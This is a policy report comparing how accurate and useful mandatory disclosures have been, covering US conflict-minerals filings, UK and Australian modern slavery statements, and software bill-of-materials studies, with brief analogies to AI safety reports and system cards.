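Because companies use the same tools, they describe their work in much the same way. They share a questionnaire, and an estimated 94 per cent of those that did due diligence in 2023 also cited the same method, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In an invented example, a company could write, "We surveyed our suppliers using the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template and were unable to determine the origin of all our minerals." That sentence meets the definition of boilerplate, but on GAO's figures it would have been true of roughly half of the companies that filed that year.

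Many reports were vague or weak from the start. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, examined the first year's reports and found that only about 7 per cent of companies reported strong due diligence measures.

The SEC's original rule would have required at least one definite statement from any company that could not show that a product was free of metal that had helped armed groups. The company would have had to describe the product as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" in its filing and on its website. The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, decided in April 2014, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but struck down this requirement for violating the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The AI developer xAI has since raised a free-speech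 objection to California's training-data law.

Weeks before the first filings were due, SEC staff responded to the ruling by telling companies that they did not have to use any label, and that they would need an audit only if they chose to call their products "DRC conflict free". A company therefore had to pay for an audit to make the clearest favourable claim available, but could say "unable to determine" without one.

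In GAO's 2020 sample of 100 companies, only two used the label, and one of them had not filed the audit. No company in the 2023 sample used it. Across all filers, only 12 companies submitted an audit in 2020 and 7 in 2023, and 114 companies in 2023 cited the staff's guidance as their reason for not submitting one. Companies would have had less reason to avoid the label if the SEC had required an audit whether or not they used it. Illinois's AI law does not have this flaw because it will require an audit of every large developer.

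Hardly anyone checked the audits either. Congress had told the Department of Commerce to assess their accuracy and report by January 2013. By July 2016 the department had assessed none, and officials told GAO that they lacked the knowledge and skills to do so. The department later reviewed the 19 audits from 2016, but in January 2018 it declined to develop recommendations while the SEC was reconsidering its rule. As of February 2026 it had taken no further action.

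### When the regulator stopped enforcing

In April 2017, after the final judgment in the manufacturers' case, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the due-diligence part of their filing. The country-of-origin inquiry remained compulsory. The staff called the statement temporary, and it does not bind the SEC's commissioners. It was still in effect in 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

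Most companies kept doing due diligence, which suggests that fear of the SEC was not their main reason for it. An estimated 79 per cent of filers did it in 2015, 78 per cent in 2020 and 94 per cent in 2023. The number of filers was already falling before the statement, and the decline sped up only briefly. The number fell by 53 in 2016, 65 in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 34 in 2019.

In 2018, 35 per cent of the companies that did due diligence concluded that their metal might have come from the region. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2020) put the share at 17 per cent for 2019, and SEC staff could not explain the fall. The share rose to 38 per cent a year later, so the 2017 statement is not an obvious cause of the drop.

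No study appears to have isolated the statement's effect on the quality of the reports. Doing so would be hard because the statement applied to every company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. GAO's only evidence is interviews and the filings that mention the guidance. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies took the statement to mean there would be no penalties and wrote less, or stopped filing. Others had noticed no change, and one said companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business.

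The second account better fits the figures on how much work companies did, but it is little help in judging whether the work was any good. Only 7 per cent of companies reported strong measures in 2014, so the quality of most reports was already low and could not fall much.

### Did the reports change anything?

Weak reports were more useful together than individually. A company that can't name the mine can often name the smelter, and an estimated 63 per cent of companies that did due diligence in 2020 listed theirs. The filings revealed more than a thousand smelters and refiners worldwide, up from about 180 previously identified, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025). Others can compare and check smelters' names, unlike most of the prose around them.

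The reports also seem to have changed what companies bought. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that companies sourced more responsibly when the public paid more attention to their filings. Demand rose for metal from certified smelters. After the filings began, conflict became less likely in territories with a typical number of small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in those with a typical number of small gold mines.

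GAO's 2024 report, by contrast, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. It compared the parts of the eastern DRC likely to be most affected by the rule with those likely to be less affected, from 2004 to 2022. Violence spread around gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose by 43 to 95 per cent compared with the years before the law. GAO generally found no decline in violence around mines for the other three metals. Differences in timing may explain some of the disagreement with Baik and colleagues, because GAO measured changes from the act's passage in 2010, while their finding on conflict concerns the period after the first filings. The SEC objected to parts of GAO's method, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change the findings.

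Both studies agree about gold. The likely reason for their finding is that armed groups moved towards gold because it is the hardest metal to trace and mostly goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule does not cover. AI developers might respond similarly to disclosure rules, for example by keeping their riskiest models in-house, where California does not require a public report.

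Violence is a poor measure of whether the reports were accurate, though, because even perfectly accurate filings could have left the militias just as strong. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected a disclosure rule alone to bring peace to the region, given its ethnic tensions, corruption and foreign interference. In June 2026, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee sent President Trump a letter asking him to end, revise or waive the rule, and it blurred the distinction between the quality of the filings and their effect on violence. The letter quoted the law professor Jeff Schwartz, who concluded in 2016 that the filings did not contain enough information for the law to work as intended, and then described GAO's result on violence as a similar finding.

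The letter also put the cost of compliance at $709 million and six million staff hours. That estimate comes from a newspaper article published in 2015, when companies were still setting up their compliance systems, and works out at about $540,000 for each company that filed in the first year. The EU Tax Observatory found that once the systems were in place, the average cost was €30,000 to €70,000 a year. If the rule ended, companies that have already built those systems would save only this annual cost.

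## Did modern slavery statements improve with practice?

A company that files a conflict-minerals report has to answer a question of fact, even if the answer is "unable to determine". In a modern slavery statement, a company can spend several pages describing its own efforts without reporting anything about actual workers. Researchers have graded these statements since 2016, and one Australian project graded largely the same companies two years in a row. Scores rose a little, mostly because more companies had adopted policies, supplier codes and staff training. The statements contained only slightly more evidence that anyone was finding and stopping abuse.

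### What the two Acts require

The UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* covers companies and partnerships, British or foreign, that do business in the UK and have a yearly turnover of £36 million or more. Every year, each must publish a statement on the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from a prominent place on its homepage.

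Companies decide almost all of a statement's content. The Act lists six optional topics: the company's structure and supply chains, its policies, its due diligence, its risks, the effectiveness of its measures, and staff training. A company can even comply by stating that it has taken no steps, according to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026).

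Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires companies with a turnover of at least A$100 million to describe their modern slavery risks, what they are doing about them and how they judge whether that works. Their statements must also explain how they consulted the other companies they own or control. The government publishes the statements in a central register, where anyone can compare them. The UK opened a similar register in March 2021, but using it is voluntary.

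Neither the UK nor Australia has fined a company for a bad statement, because neither country's Act provides for fines. In the UK, the government can only ask the High Court for an injunction ordering a company to comply, and the law firm Linklaters knows of no case in which it has done so (*UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting*, 2026). Australia has no financial penalty even for failing to report, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (*Tougher anti-slavery prevention requirements anticipated*). Like the Australian Act, California's SB 53 lists compulsory topics, but it also carries civil penalties.

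### Two rounds from the same companies

The best evidence of change over time comes from Australia. In *Paper Promises*, Sinclair and Dinshaw examined 102 statements from the first round of reporting. They chose companies that bought clothes from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand or horticultural produce from Australia, because public reports had repeatedly exposed abuse in all four sectors. They checked whether each company gave meaningful information on every mandatory topic, named its sector's known risks, and described action likely to help workers.

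*Two years of corporate reporting under Australia's Modern Slavery Act* (Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise on the second round of statements, covering 95 of the same companies.

| Share of companies that | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed every mandatory topic | 23% | 34% |
| Named the obvious risks in their sector | 48% | 57% |
| Named the countries of their suppliers | 25% | 31% |
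| Expressed a commitment to a living wage in their supply chains | 14% | 21% |
| Described some form of effective action | 27% | 33% |
| Did human rights due diligence on new suppliers | 25% | 26% |
| Disclosed evidence of responsible purchasing | 19% | 20% |
| Worked with unions, migrant groups or civil society | 34% | 35% |
| Disclosed an allegation or case of slavery | 8% | 14% |

The average score rose from 37 to 44 per cent. Most of the larger gains were in things a company can do by writing more, such as covering a missing topic or naming a risk that newspapers had already reported. The one-point gains arose only because the second group was smaller. In each round, about 25 companies reported due diligence on new suppliers and about 19 showed evidence of responsible purchasing, which means paying suppliers enough and on time so that they are not pushed into exploiting workers. The number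 of companies describing some effective action rose from about 28 to 31.

The last row is more encouraging, since eight companies disclosed an allegation or case in the first round and about 13 did in the second. These companies reported bad news, which no company in GAO's minerals samples did about armed groups. But some of them may only have been responding to allegations that were already public.

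Companies dropping out could also have raised the average, as may have happened with the minerals filings. Three of the five lowest scorers from the first round had no second statement on the register. Dinshaw and colleagues gave a zero to three companies that admitted they had not filed, and left out seven others. Even if all seven had scored zero, the average would still have risen to about 41 per cent, so some improvement was probably real.

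Practice didn't close the gap between good and bad reporters. The lowest-scoring company that filed was the same both times, a healthcare supplier that went from 10 to 12 per cent, while the top score rose from 83 to 89. The government had predicted a "race to the top", and a few companies did seem to respond that way. Dinshaw and colleagues judged that 9 per cent showed both meaningful engagement and improvement.

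The researchers also found that, by the second round of statements, companies had not fulfilled 56 per cent of the commitments they made in the first. Some companies had largely reused the previous year's text.

### What British companies wrote, and what they left out

The main British study, *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (Young and Gad, 2022), found a similar mix of broad claims and missing detail. It was commissioned by the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in the UK, and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner. The study assessed the latest statements and annual reports of 100 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, from the very largest to fairly small ones, on 90 points. Analysts rated the disclosure on each point as none, some or full, and Young and Gad mainly counted the full disclosures.

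Twelve of the 100 companies had no statement, although the law required one from all of them. Analysts judged only 36 per cent of the statements clear and easy to read. The longest were often no more informative than the others, because companies had padded them with boilerplate.

More companies claimed to have a process than reported its results. Seventy per cent claimed to assess the risk of slavery in their supply chains, but only 40 per cent adequately described the risks they had found, and 28 per cent published a plan for dealing with risks. Thirty-nine per cent named at least one performance indicator and explained why they used it, but only 25 per cent gave results, and 12 per cent confirmed that they had based decisions on those results.

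Young and Gad also found that companies reported much more about their own offices than about their suppliers' factories. Seventy-one per cent of companies had a formal way for their own staff to complain, but only 18 per cent made sure their suppliers had one. Perhaps most tellingly, only 18 per cent reported speaking directly to workers in the supply chain, for instance in interviews or on site visits.

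The statements linked on the government's voluntary registry were often out of date too. At the end of March 2022, 72 per cent of the companies had a link there, but only 14 per cent of those companies had linked to a statement for 2021. The rest still linked to one for 2020 or 2019.

Young and Gad found higher scores than in 2018 in most of the recommended areas. They adapted their scoring from that year's review of the hundred largest listed companies by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable. The newer sample included many smaller companies, which tend to disclose less, so the comparison is more likely to understate the improvement than to exaggerate it. Even so, Young and Gad described the statements as "largely descriptive and superficial".

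The largest companies wrote the most informative statements, but among the rest, size made little difference. Companies in sectors that rely heavily on manual labour, such as mining and food, gave more detail than technology and financial companies. Public attention may explain both patterns, although a mining company also has more risks to report. Leading AI developers are large and closely watched, which is one reason to expect somewhat better documents from them than from the average company in these studies.

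### Why the scores do not form a trend

Comparing the Australian headline figures by date is misleading, because the researchers looked at different companies and asked different questions. In 2021 a study of large listed companies found 33 per cent potentially non-compliant. Sinclair and Dinshaw found that 77 per cent of the companies they studied left out at least one mandatory topic in the same round of reporting, and 66 per cent did so in the second. In 2025 another project found that 64 per cent fell short.

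The 33 per cent comes from the Australian Council of Superannuation Investors (ACSI), which represents pension funds. Its *Moving from paper to practice* (2021) assessed 151 first-year statements from the ASX200, the 200 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange. Almost all addressed the key topics "in some way", which ACSI counted as enough. Most failures were procedural, such as not making clear which companies in a group the statement covered. Sinclair and Dinshaw looked for meaningful information on each topic, and they had picked companies in sectors with known abuse. The statements ACSI assessed did much worse on quality than on compliance, averaging 15.4 out of 41 points, or about 38 per cent. Sinclair and Dinshaw's average was almost the same, at 37 per cent, but this is a coincidence because the two scales measure different things.

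The 64 per cent comes from Walk Free, an Australian anti-slavery group, and WikiRate, a platform on which volunteers and students collect data about companies. They looked at more than 2,000 British and Australian statements, according to Procurement and Supply's *Australia’s modern slavery laws are failing, according to new research*. Only 20 per cent of the UK statements met the minimum requirements. This seems inconsistent with Young and Gad's sample, in which 87 per cent of companies had a visible link on the homepage and a board member had signed 92 per cent of the statements, because the UK minimum consists of little more than these formalities. The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap, since listed companies have legal departments and many of the other companies covered by the Act are much smaller. The scoring may also matter. WikiRate and the Walk Free Foundation's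 *Beyond Compliance* (2018) describes the project as relying on non-expert researchers and 15 measures at that time.

Walk Free and WikiRate scored both countries in one project, and Australian companies did better. They credit Australia's stricter legal requirements and clearer government guidance. This is plausible, and would mean that a compulsory list of topics improves coverage even without fines. But the list has clearly not been enough, since nearly two-thirds of statements still fall short in the law's seventh year.

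### Cheap measures first

Policies and training improve first because they take little time and money and the company controls them. A legal department can write a supplier code in a few weeks. Finding out who picks the cotton for a supplier's supplier may take years, and it may uncover forced labor.

*Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, by Pinnington, Meehan and Benstead, researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Manchester, analysed 190 UK modern slavery statements from companies that sell to the government and gave detailed counts for 95 of them. It used a framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, which has 42 criteria and describes basic, good and excellent responses. Companies did best on structure, policies and training. Fewer than half reached even the basic level on risk, due diligence and performance indicators.

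The statements were weakest on tracing suppliers, which the other areas depend on because a company cannot assess the risks at a supplier it doesn't know about. Of the 95 statements, 93 neither described tracing suppliers beyond the first tier nor included a plan to do so. Eighty showed no meaningful transparency, and only nine reached the basic level.

About two-thirds of the companies mentioned due diligence, but often in ways that had little to do with slavery. The delivery company Whistl described criminal-record checks and references for its own employees and contract workers. Carlisle Security promised to "undertake audits on those where we consider the exposure to be greatest". Like the hypothetical claim that a model "was extensively tested", this promise is almost impossible to disprove, because the company alone decides where exposure is greatest and how many audits are enough.

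Pinnington and colleagues also noticed how alike the statements were, and concluded that companies were following one another towards a common standard well short of the law's aims. ACSI described a similar pattern in Australia as a "race to the middle", in which most companies tried to satisfy the law without disclosing more than their main competitors.

The claim that companies copy each other's statements is inferred from the statements' well-documented similarity. Companies that have never read each other's statements could still produce similar ones, because they follow the same six headings and official guidance, and may hire the same law firms. ACSI suspected that some of the compliance failures it found came from law firms interpreting the Act differently. To distinguish copying from these other causes, a researcher would have to show that wording spread from earlier statements to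 later ones. Whatever the cause, readers learn little about the particular company from such statements.

System cards could develop the same way. A developer can add pages on its safety committees, staff training and testing procedures every year, and a reviewer who counts topics would record an improvement even if the developer published no more unfavourable test results than before.

### Are the statements true?

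None of these studies can show whether the statements became more accurate. The researchers scored what companies wrote, and did not interview workers, inspect factories or ask for audit records. A company that invented a training programme would therefore have scored as well as one that ran it. Dinshaw and colleagues warn that they did not try to verify that companies were doing what they described, and that a high score does not mean a company's supply chain is free of slavery.

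Two parts of the Australian research come closer to testing whether the statements are true. The first compares them with public reports on each sector, which can reveal an important omission but can't expose a false claim. Three in four of the clothing companies buying from China failed to mention the risk of forced labour among Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, in their first statements. A year later, after the researchers had pointed this out in a published report, 72 per cent still failed to mention it. For seafood from Thailand, the share of companies that failed to identify the risk rose slightly, from 40 to 43 per cent.

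Ignorance probably doesn't explain these omissions. Journalists, campaigners and official inquiries had written about the abuse for years, so companies could have found it with a simple search. They may have kept silent because naming the risk would invite questions about their own suppliers, or because their lawyers saw no benefit in naming it.

The second is the check on promises. A commitment to do something by next year is specific enough to be broken, unlike most of the text in these statements. But the evidence still comes from the companies themselves, and some may have kept promises without mentioning it or reported progress they did not make.

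Only 14 per cent of companies in the 2025 Walk Free and WikiRate data reported any cases of modern slavery in their supply chains. The figure was 28 per cent in electronics, 25 per cent in clothing and 9 per cent in hospitality. Because an estimated 50 million people are in modern slavery worldwide, Walk Free and WikiRate suspect that the other companies either did not look properly or did not want to share what they found. Readers cannot tell which, just as they could not tell Dye's uninformed managers from the ones hiding bad news.

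This uncertainty puts the companies that look hardest at a disadvantage. Hewlett Packard disclosed that audits had found signs of modern slavery at eight suppliers, including workers who had paid recruitment fees and one case of withheld passports. Pinnington and colleagues call this disclosure one of the best examples they found, but a careless reader might conclude that Hewlett Packard has a bigger problem than a competitor that found nothing because it never checked. Pinnington and colleagues therefore want investors and public buyers to favour companies that report problems and fix them over those that report "no issues found". They would also reward companies for admitting which parts of their supply chains they have not examined, which few did.

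### Penalties, and a turn away from reporting

Both governments now plan to punish bad reporting. The UK's Immigration and Asylum Bill would require statements to cover a set of topics and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that fail to comply without a reasonable excuse. The government introduced the bill in June 2026, and it reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

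The bill would do more to get companies to publish statements than to make those statements accurate. On several topics, a company could still report that it had taken no action, as long as it gave reasons. The person signing would have to confirm that the statement is accurate to the best of their knowledge. That should discourage deliberate lies, but a director who has never asked about conditions at a supplier could still honestly sign. BIICL expects more companies to publish statements if the bill passes, but doubts that the content will get much better.

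The Australian government announced in July 2026 that it would introduce civil penalties for breaching the reporting rules and create a new crime. *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (Attorney-General’s Department, 2026) proposes that a company with revenue above A$100 million could be guilty of this crime if slavery occurs in its supply chain, unless the company shows that it took reasonable steps to prevent it. Consultation on the plan closed on 25 September.

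The UK government has also decided that reporting is not enough. In November 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told Parliament that the existing system was "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". In *Responsible Business Conduct*, Reynolds (2026) promised a law requiring companies with turnover above £350 million to identify and address abuse in their supply chains. American trade policy may have led both governments to act sooner. The US administration cited the UK's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs, according to UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). Walk Free (2026) noted that Australia's reform might reduce a proposed US tariff on its exports from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

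Reynolds's plan includes a regulator that could investigate companies suspected of selling goods made with forced labour, and order the goods off the market if a company has neglected its duties. If the regulator publishes its findings, researchers will be able to compare at least some companies' statements with evidence the companies did not write.

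## How accurate are software component lists, which outsiders can check?

The researchers who graded modern slavery statements did not inspect any factories, so they could not say whether the statements were true. A list of a program's components is easier to check, because anyone can take the program apart and see what is in it. Several research groups have done this or something close to it since 2024. They found mistakes in most of the lists they checked, and few of those mistakes look deliberate.

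### What the lists contain

Developers build most software out of packages, ready-made code that other people publish. Packages rely on other packages, so a program can contain hundreds of components that its own developers never chose. When someone finds a security flaw in a popular package, a company may not know which of its products contain it. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in a widely used Java package. A patch was available within 16 days, but *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) notes that a US government review board warned the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer".

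A software bill of materials, or SBOM, should make the search quicker, because a security tool can compare the list with a database of known flaws. After a 2021 presidential order called for SBOMs, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) named seven pieces of information that each should include. Four describe each component: its supplier, name, version and unique identifier. The other three are how the components depend on one another, who produced the list, and when.

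Most developers generate an SBOM with a tool that reads the files in which they declare their packages. A manifest names the packages that the developers chose, often with a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.2.3 up to 2.0.0. A lockfile records the exact version of every installed package, including those that other packages needed. A tool can therefore list the packages much more easily from a lockfile than from a manifest.

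Other tools work from the finished program. Java programs often carry labels that identify their components, but many other programs do not, so a tool must search their code for traces of components in its database. *RelicBOM* (2026) points out that such a tool will miss anything not in the database, such as a manufacturer's private components. Developers can also record the components while they build the program, or monitor it as it runs, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

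### Precision and recall

Researchers score these lists on precision, the share of entries that are right, and recall, the share of the program's components that the list includes.

Suppose a program has 100 components and its SBOM has 90 entries, 80 of them right. The SBOM's precision is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The ten wrong entries may send staff looking for flaws in code the program doesn't contain. The 20 missing components are more dangerous, because nobody will think to check them.

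Precision or recall alone is misleading. For software with 100 components, a list with a single correct entry would have perfect precision but only 1 per cent recall. A list of every package ever published would have nearly perfect recall and almost no precision. Of the four tests of accuracy for safety reports, recall corresponds to coverage and precision to truth.

To calculate either number, a researcher needs a ground truth, meaning a trustworthy record of what the program contains. Without one, they can only compare one list with another.

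### Different tools, different lists

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) started with that kind of comparison in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*. They ran four popular tools (Trivy, Syft, Microsoft's SBOM Tool and the one built into the code-sharing site GitHub) on 7,876 open-source projects in nine programming languages. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of components on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 90 entries that share 60 contain 120 different entries between them and score 50 per cent. For most projects, the tools' lists had little in common.

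A low score can exaggerate the problem, since some tools found the same package but wrote its name differently, and two tools can also score high by making the same mistake. So Yu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a ground truth. They had Python's standard installer simulate an installation, then checked the tools' lists against the packages it would install. Microsoft's tool had a precision of 74 per cent and a recall of 73 per cent. The other three each had a precision of at most 25 per cent and a recall of at most 10 per cent.

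Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested current versions of the same four tools. Their paper, *Beyond Compliance*, is unrelated to the slavery study of the same name. They collected GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects. For 600 of those projects, they also built a reference list of the actual components, based on what each programming language's own software installs or records.

| Tool | Python precision | Python recall | Java precision | Java recall | JavaScript precision | JavaScript recall |
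|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 34% | 57% | 47% | 38% | 88% | 87% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 66% | 79% | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Trivy | 20% | 32% | 56% | 55% | 65% | 27% |
| Syft | 13% | 34% | 56% | 37% | 64% | 40% |

Accuracy depended about as much on the programming language as on the tool. GitHub's good results for JavaScript were due in large part to lockfiles, since the study included only JavaScript projects that had one. In Python, GitHub's lists were longer than Microsoft's but missed more of the real components, so longer lists were not necessarily more informative, as was also true of slavery statements.

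### The lists that developers publish

In both of those studies, the researchers generated the lists themselves. Xiao, Kirat and colleagues (2025), in *JBomAudit*, checked lists that developers had published with their software. They found 47,042 SBOMs on Maven Central, a major public library of Java packages, and could download the matching program for 25,882 of them. A compiled Java program keeps the names of most of the outside code it uses, so they wrote a tool that reads those names, identifies the packages they belong to and compares the result with the SBOM.

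Of the 25,882 SBOMs, 7,907 (31 per cent) left out at least one package that the program used directly, and these SBOMs missed an average of 6.18 such packages. Wrong entries were more common, with 19,404 SBOMs (75 per cent) listing an average of 4.45 packages that the program did not use directly. Ninety per cent left out at least one package that a directly used package relied on.

The auditing tool also makes mistakes. Three Java developers spent more than 100 hours identifying the true components of 30 projects by hand. Checked against their lists, the tool was right 92 per cent of the time when it reported a missing package, but only 78 per cent of the time when it reported a wrongly listed one. But its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. It reported 57 wrong direct entries and the developers found 58, so its totals for all 25,882 SBOMs are probably about right.

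A bigger doubt about the 75 per cent figure concerns what should count as wrong. Developers had marked 83 per cent of the wrongly listed packages as "provided", meaning that the system running the program is expected to supply them. Xiao and colleagues argue that these packages do not belong in a list of what the finished program contains, but someone who wants to know everything that went into making the program might prefer to keep them.

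The 31 per cent figure is less open to argument, and the omissions can do harm. The SBOM for one Apache database driver left out logback, a logging package the driver used. Logback had a serious security flaw, and the packages it relied on had 20 more, six of them critical. A security tool that read the SBOM missed them all. About 15 per cent of the SBOMs left out at least one package with a known flaw.

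Few developers outside the Java ecosystem published SBOMs. Xiao and colleagues report only four SBOMs among 377,000 C and C++ projects on GitHub. Developers who publish one voluntarily are probably more careful than average, so lists from the rest could well be less accurate.

### Correct form, wrong content

The Java SBOMs were much better in form than in content. Computers could read all of them. Of the seven pieces of information that NTIA asks for, all the lists had four, while 91 per cent named suppliers, 93 per cent described how components depend on one another, and 87 per cent had a date. Existing quality checkers look for filled-in fields like these, so they would have passed most of the lists, including many with wrong entries.

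*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on 3,287 projects and found the same problem. Every tool filled in all the fields that the two main SBOM formats require. Those fields mostly describe the file itself, such as its format, and Wang and colleagues warn that they create an "illusion of completeness". One tool, ScanCode, produced files for 100 Python projects without finding any of their packages. Half the files listed only the project itself, and the rest listed only ScanCode.

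A list can also be mostly correct but omit required information. None of GitHub's 10,000 SBOMs met NTIA's minimum requirements, because GitHub never names a supplier, but nearly nine in ten of its JavaScript entries were correct.

Counting blank fields can also miss omitted packages and wrong version numbers. Every indirect package in GitHub's SBOMs had a version number, but Bhuiyan and colleagues found that when GitHub's tool doesn't know a package's version, it leaves out everything that package relies on. Microsoft's tool gave a version for every component, but in Python about 30 per cent of the versions were wrong even when the tool had identified the right package.

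### Where the mistakes come from

Missing version data causes many of the errors. Yu and colleagues found that developers had given an exact version for only 46 per cent of the packages in Python's most common type of manifest. The tools Trivy and Syft left out the rest without warning. GitHub's tool copied the manifest's version range into the SBOM, and Microsoft's looked up the newest version in the range, which may not be the one the developers used.

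An entry without a version is too vague to be much use. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up the Python package setuptools in a database of flaws. Version 77.0.3 had two known flaws, but a search without a version returned six, and a reader couldn't tell which applied.

Tools also miss code that developers bundle into a program without declaring it. Reichmann and colleagues wrote two tiny packages and added them to test programs in different ways, so they knew what each program contained. They ran 45 tests in six languages on five tools. The tools found most of the packages installed through a package manager, the software normally used for this. But when the researchers copied a source file into a program, no tool detected it. The tools also missed most of the code added while the program was being built or run. Missing copied code is a large gap, since an industry study they cite estimated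 that developers had copied and pasted 12.3 per cent of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024.

Some disagreements about what belongs on a list have no right answer because there is no agreed definition of a component. As Reichmann and colleagues read the definitions, the operating system's own libraries count under the US presidential order but not under NTIA's definition. Code that a program loads while running counts for Germany's cybersecurity agency but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The researchers propose counting any outside code that ships with the product in executable form or runs as part of it.

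Tools for writing and testing software raise the same difficulty. They make up 76 per cent of the packages that JavaScript manifests declare, but very little of their code reaches the customer. Trivy leaves them out of its lists, while Syft includes them. Yu and colleagues think either choice is defensible, but the SBOM formats they examined had no field for recording the choice, so a reader could not tell which rule a list followed.

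Other errors are ordinary bugs. In a Python manifest, a backslash at the end of a line means the entry continues on the next line. None of the four tools that Yu and colleagues tested handled this correctly, and they misread or skipped such entries in about 1.8 per cent of Python projects. An attacker could exploit these bugs by declaring a malicious package in a way that the installer reads but the SBOM tool misses.

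Tools also handle failure differently. ORT, one of the five that Reichmann and colleagues tested, stops with an error message if it can't find a file it needs. Others produce an empty list, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the program has no outside components. A comment in the source code of another tool, cdxgen, reads "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM".

Still, many of the mistakes start in the files that the tools read. Two plug-ins generated 99.9 per cent of the Java SBOMs, and each relied on a single manifest. Of the direct packages missing from those SBOMs, 77 per cent were also missing from the manifest.

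In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) tested how much component lists improve when the tools that make them get better input. They gave Trivy and Syft lockfiles from 1,936 projects in four languages, and both tools' lists matched the lockfiles perfectly. This shows that both tools work well when they have complete information, but it doesn't prove that the lists matched the programs, because the lockfiles also served as the ground truth and lockfiles don't record copied code. Only 31 per cent of the 2,414 projects collected came with a lockfile. The researchers could generate one automatically for 96 per cent of the Rust projects that lacked it, but for only 19 per cent of the Python ones.

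An accurate list may also be less useful than it seems. Zhou and colleagues fed lists made from lockfiles into two security scanners and checked the warnings for 16 projects by hand. They could confirm only nine of the 113 reported flaws, mainly because the programs never used the flawed part of the package. The sample is small, but the problem is general, because a list of components can show that a package is present without showing whether it endangers the program.

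### Have the lists improved since 2024?

There is little sign that the tools are coming to agree more. Wang and colleagues ran six tools in October 2024 and the latest versions of them in October 2025, producing 55,444 component lists (SBOMs). In the first round, any two tools agreed on an average of 7.8 per cent of packages for C and C++, 12.8 per cent for Java and 10.1 per cent for Python. A year later the figures were 6.8, 8.7 and 8.4 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. The tools themselves had changed a great deal, however, and on average a tool's new list agreed with its own list from the year before on only about half the packages.

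Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, as distinct from agreement, only in the first round, on 100 Python projects. The best tool had a recall of 59 per cent and produced a usable list for only 36 of the projects.

For Python, Yu and colleagues in 2024 counted an entry as right only if both the name and the version were correct, while Bhuiyan and colleagues in 2026 needed only the name. The rise in recall between the two studies, from 8 to 57 per cent for GitHub's tool and more than threefold for Trivy and Syft, may therefore overstate the improvement. Bhuiyan and colleagues also reported how often the version was right when the name was, and multiplying that figure by their recall gives a rough estimate of recall by the stricter standard.

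| Tool | Recall in 2024, name and version | Recall in 2026, name only | Recall in 2026, name and version (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 8% | 57% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 66% | 46% |
| Trivy | 10% | 32% | 9% |
| Syft | 10% | 34% | 11% |

By this estimate, three of the tools were about as accurate as before and Microsoft's was worse. The two studies used different projects, and multiplying averages is imprecise, so the decline for Microsoft's tool may not be real. But the apparent improvement in the other three comes mostly from the easier test. Researchers now understand the causes better, and developers who supply lockfiles can already get much better lists.

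### Honest mistakes and how they came to light

Most mistakes in SBOMs can be explained without assuming, as economists do when they explain vague reporting, that a company knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. The developers of the Apache driver had nothing obvious to gain by leaving out logback, and they may never have looked at the list their plug-in produced. When Xiao and colleagues reported mistakes to the maintainers of 13 projects, seven acknowledged them, and six of those had already fixed their latest SBOMs. Some developers may leave components out on purpose, for instance to hide a breach of a licence, but the studies could not distinguish these omissions from bugs.

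Safety reports on AI models could also contain innocent mistakes. A script might mark correct answers as wrong, or an employee might copy a table from the previous model's card. A penalty for lying would not correct such mistakes.

Researchers could measure the errors in SBOMs only after rebuilding the true component list from the program's code, a trial installation or test packages they had written themselves. The SBOMs looked complete, and the usual checkers would have passed them. Before Yu and colleagues had a true list to compare against, they could see that the tools disagreed but not which of them was right.

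Outsiders can check an AI developer's score on a public test in much the same way, by rerunning the test on the released model. They have nothing similar to check against for tests that the company ran but did not report. Comparing different developers' reports will show only that the reports differ.

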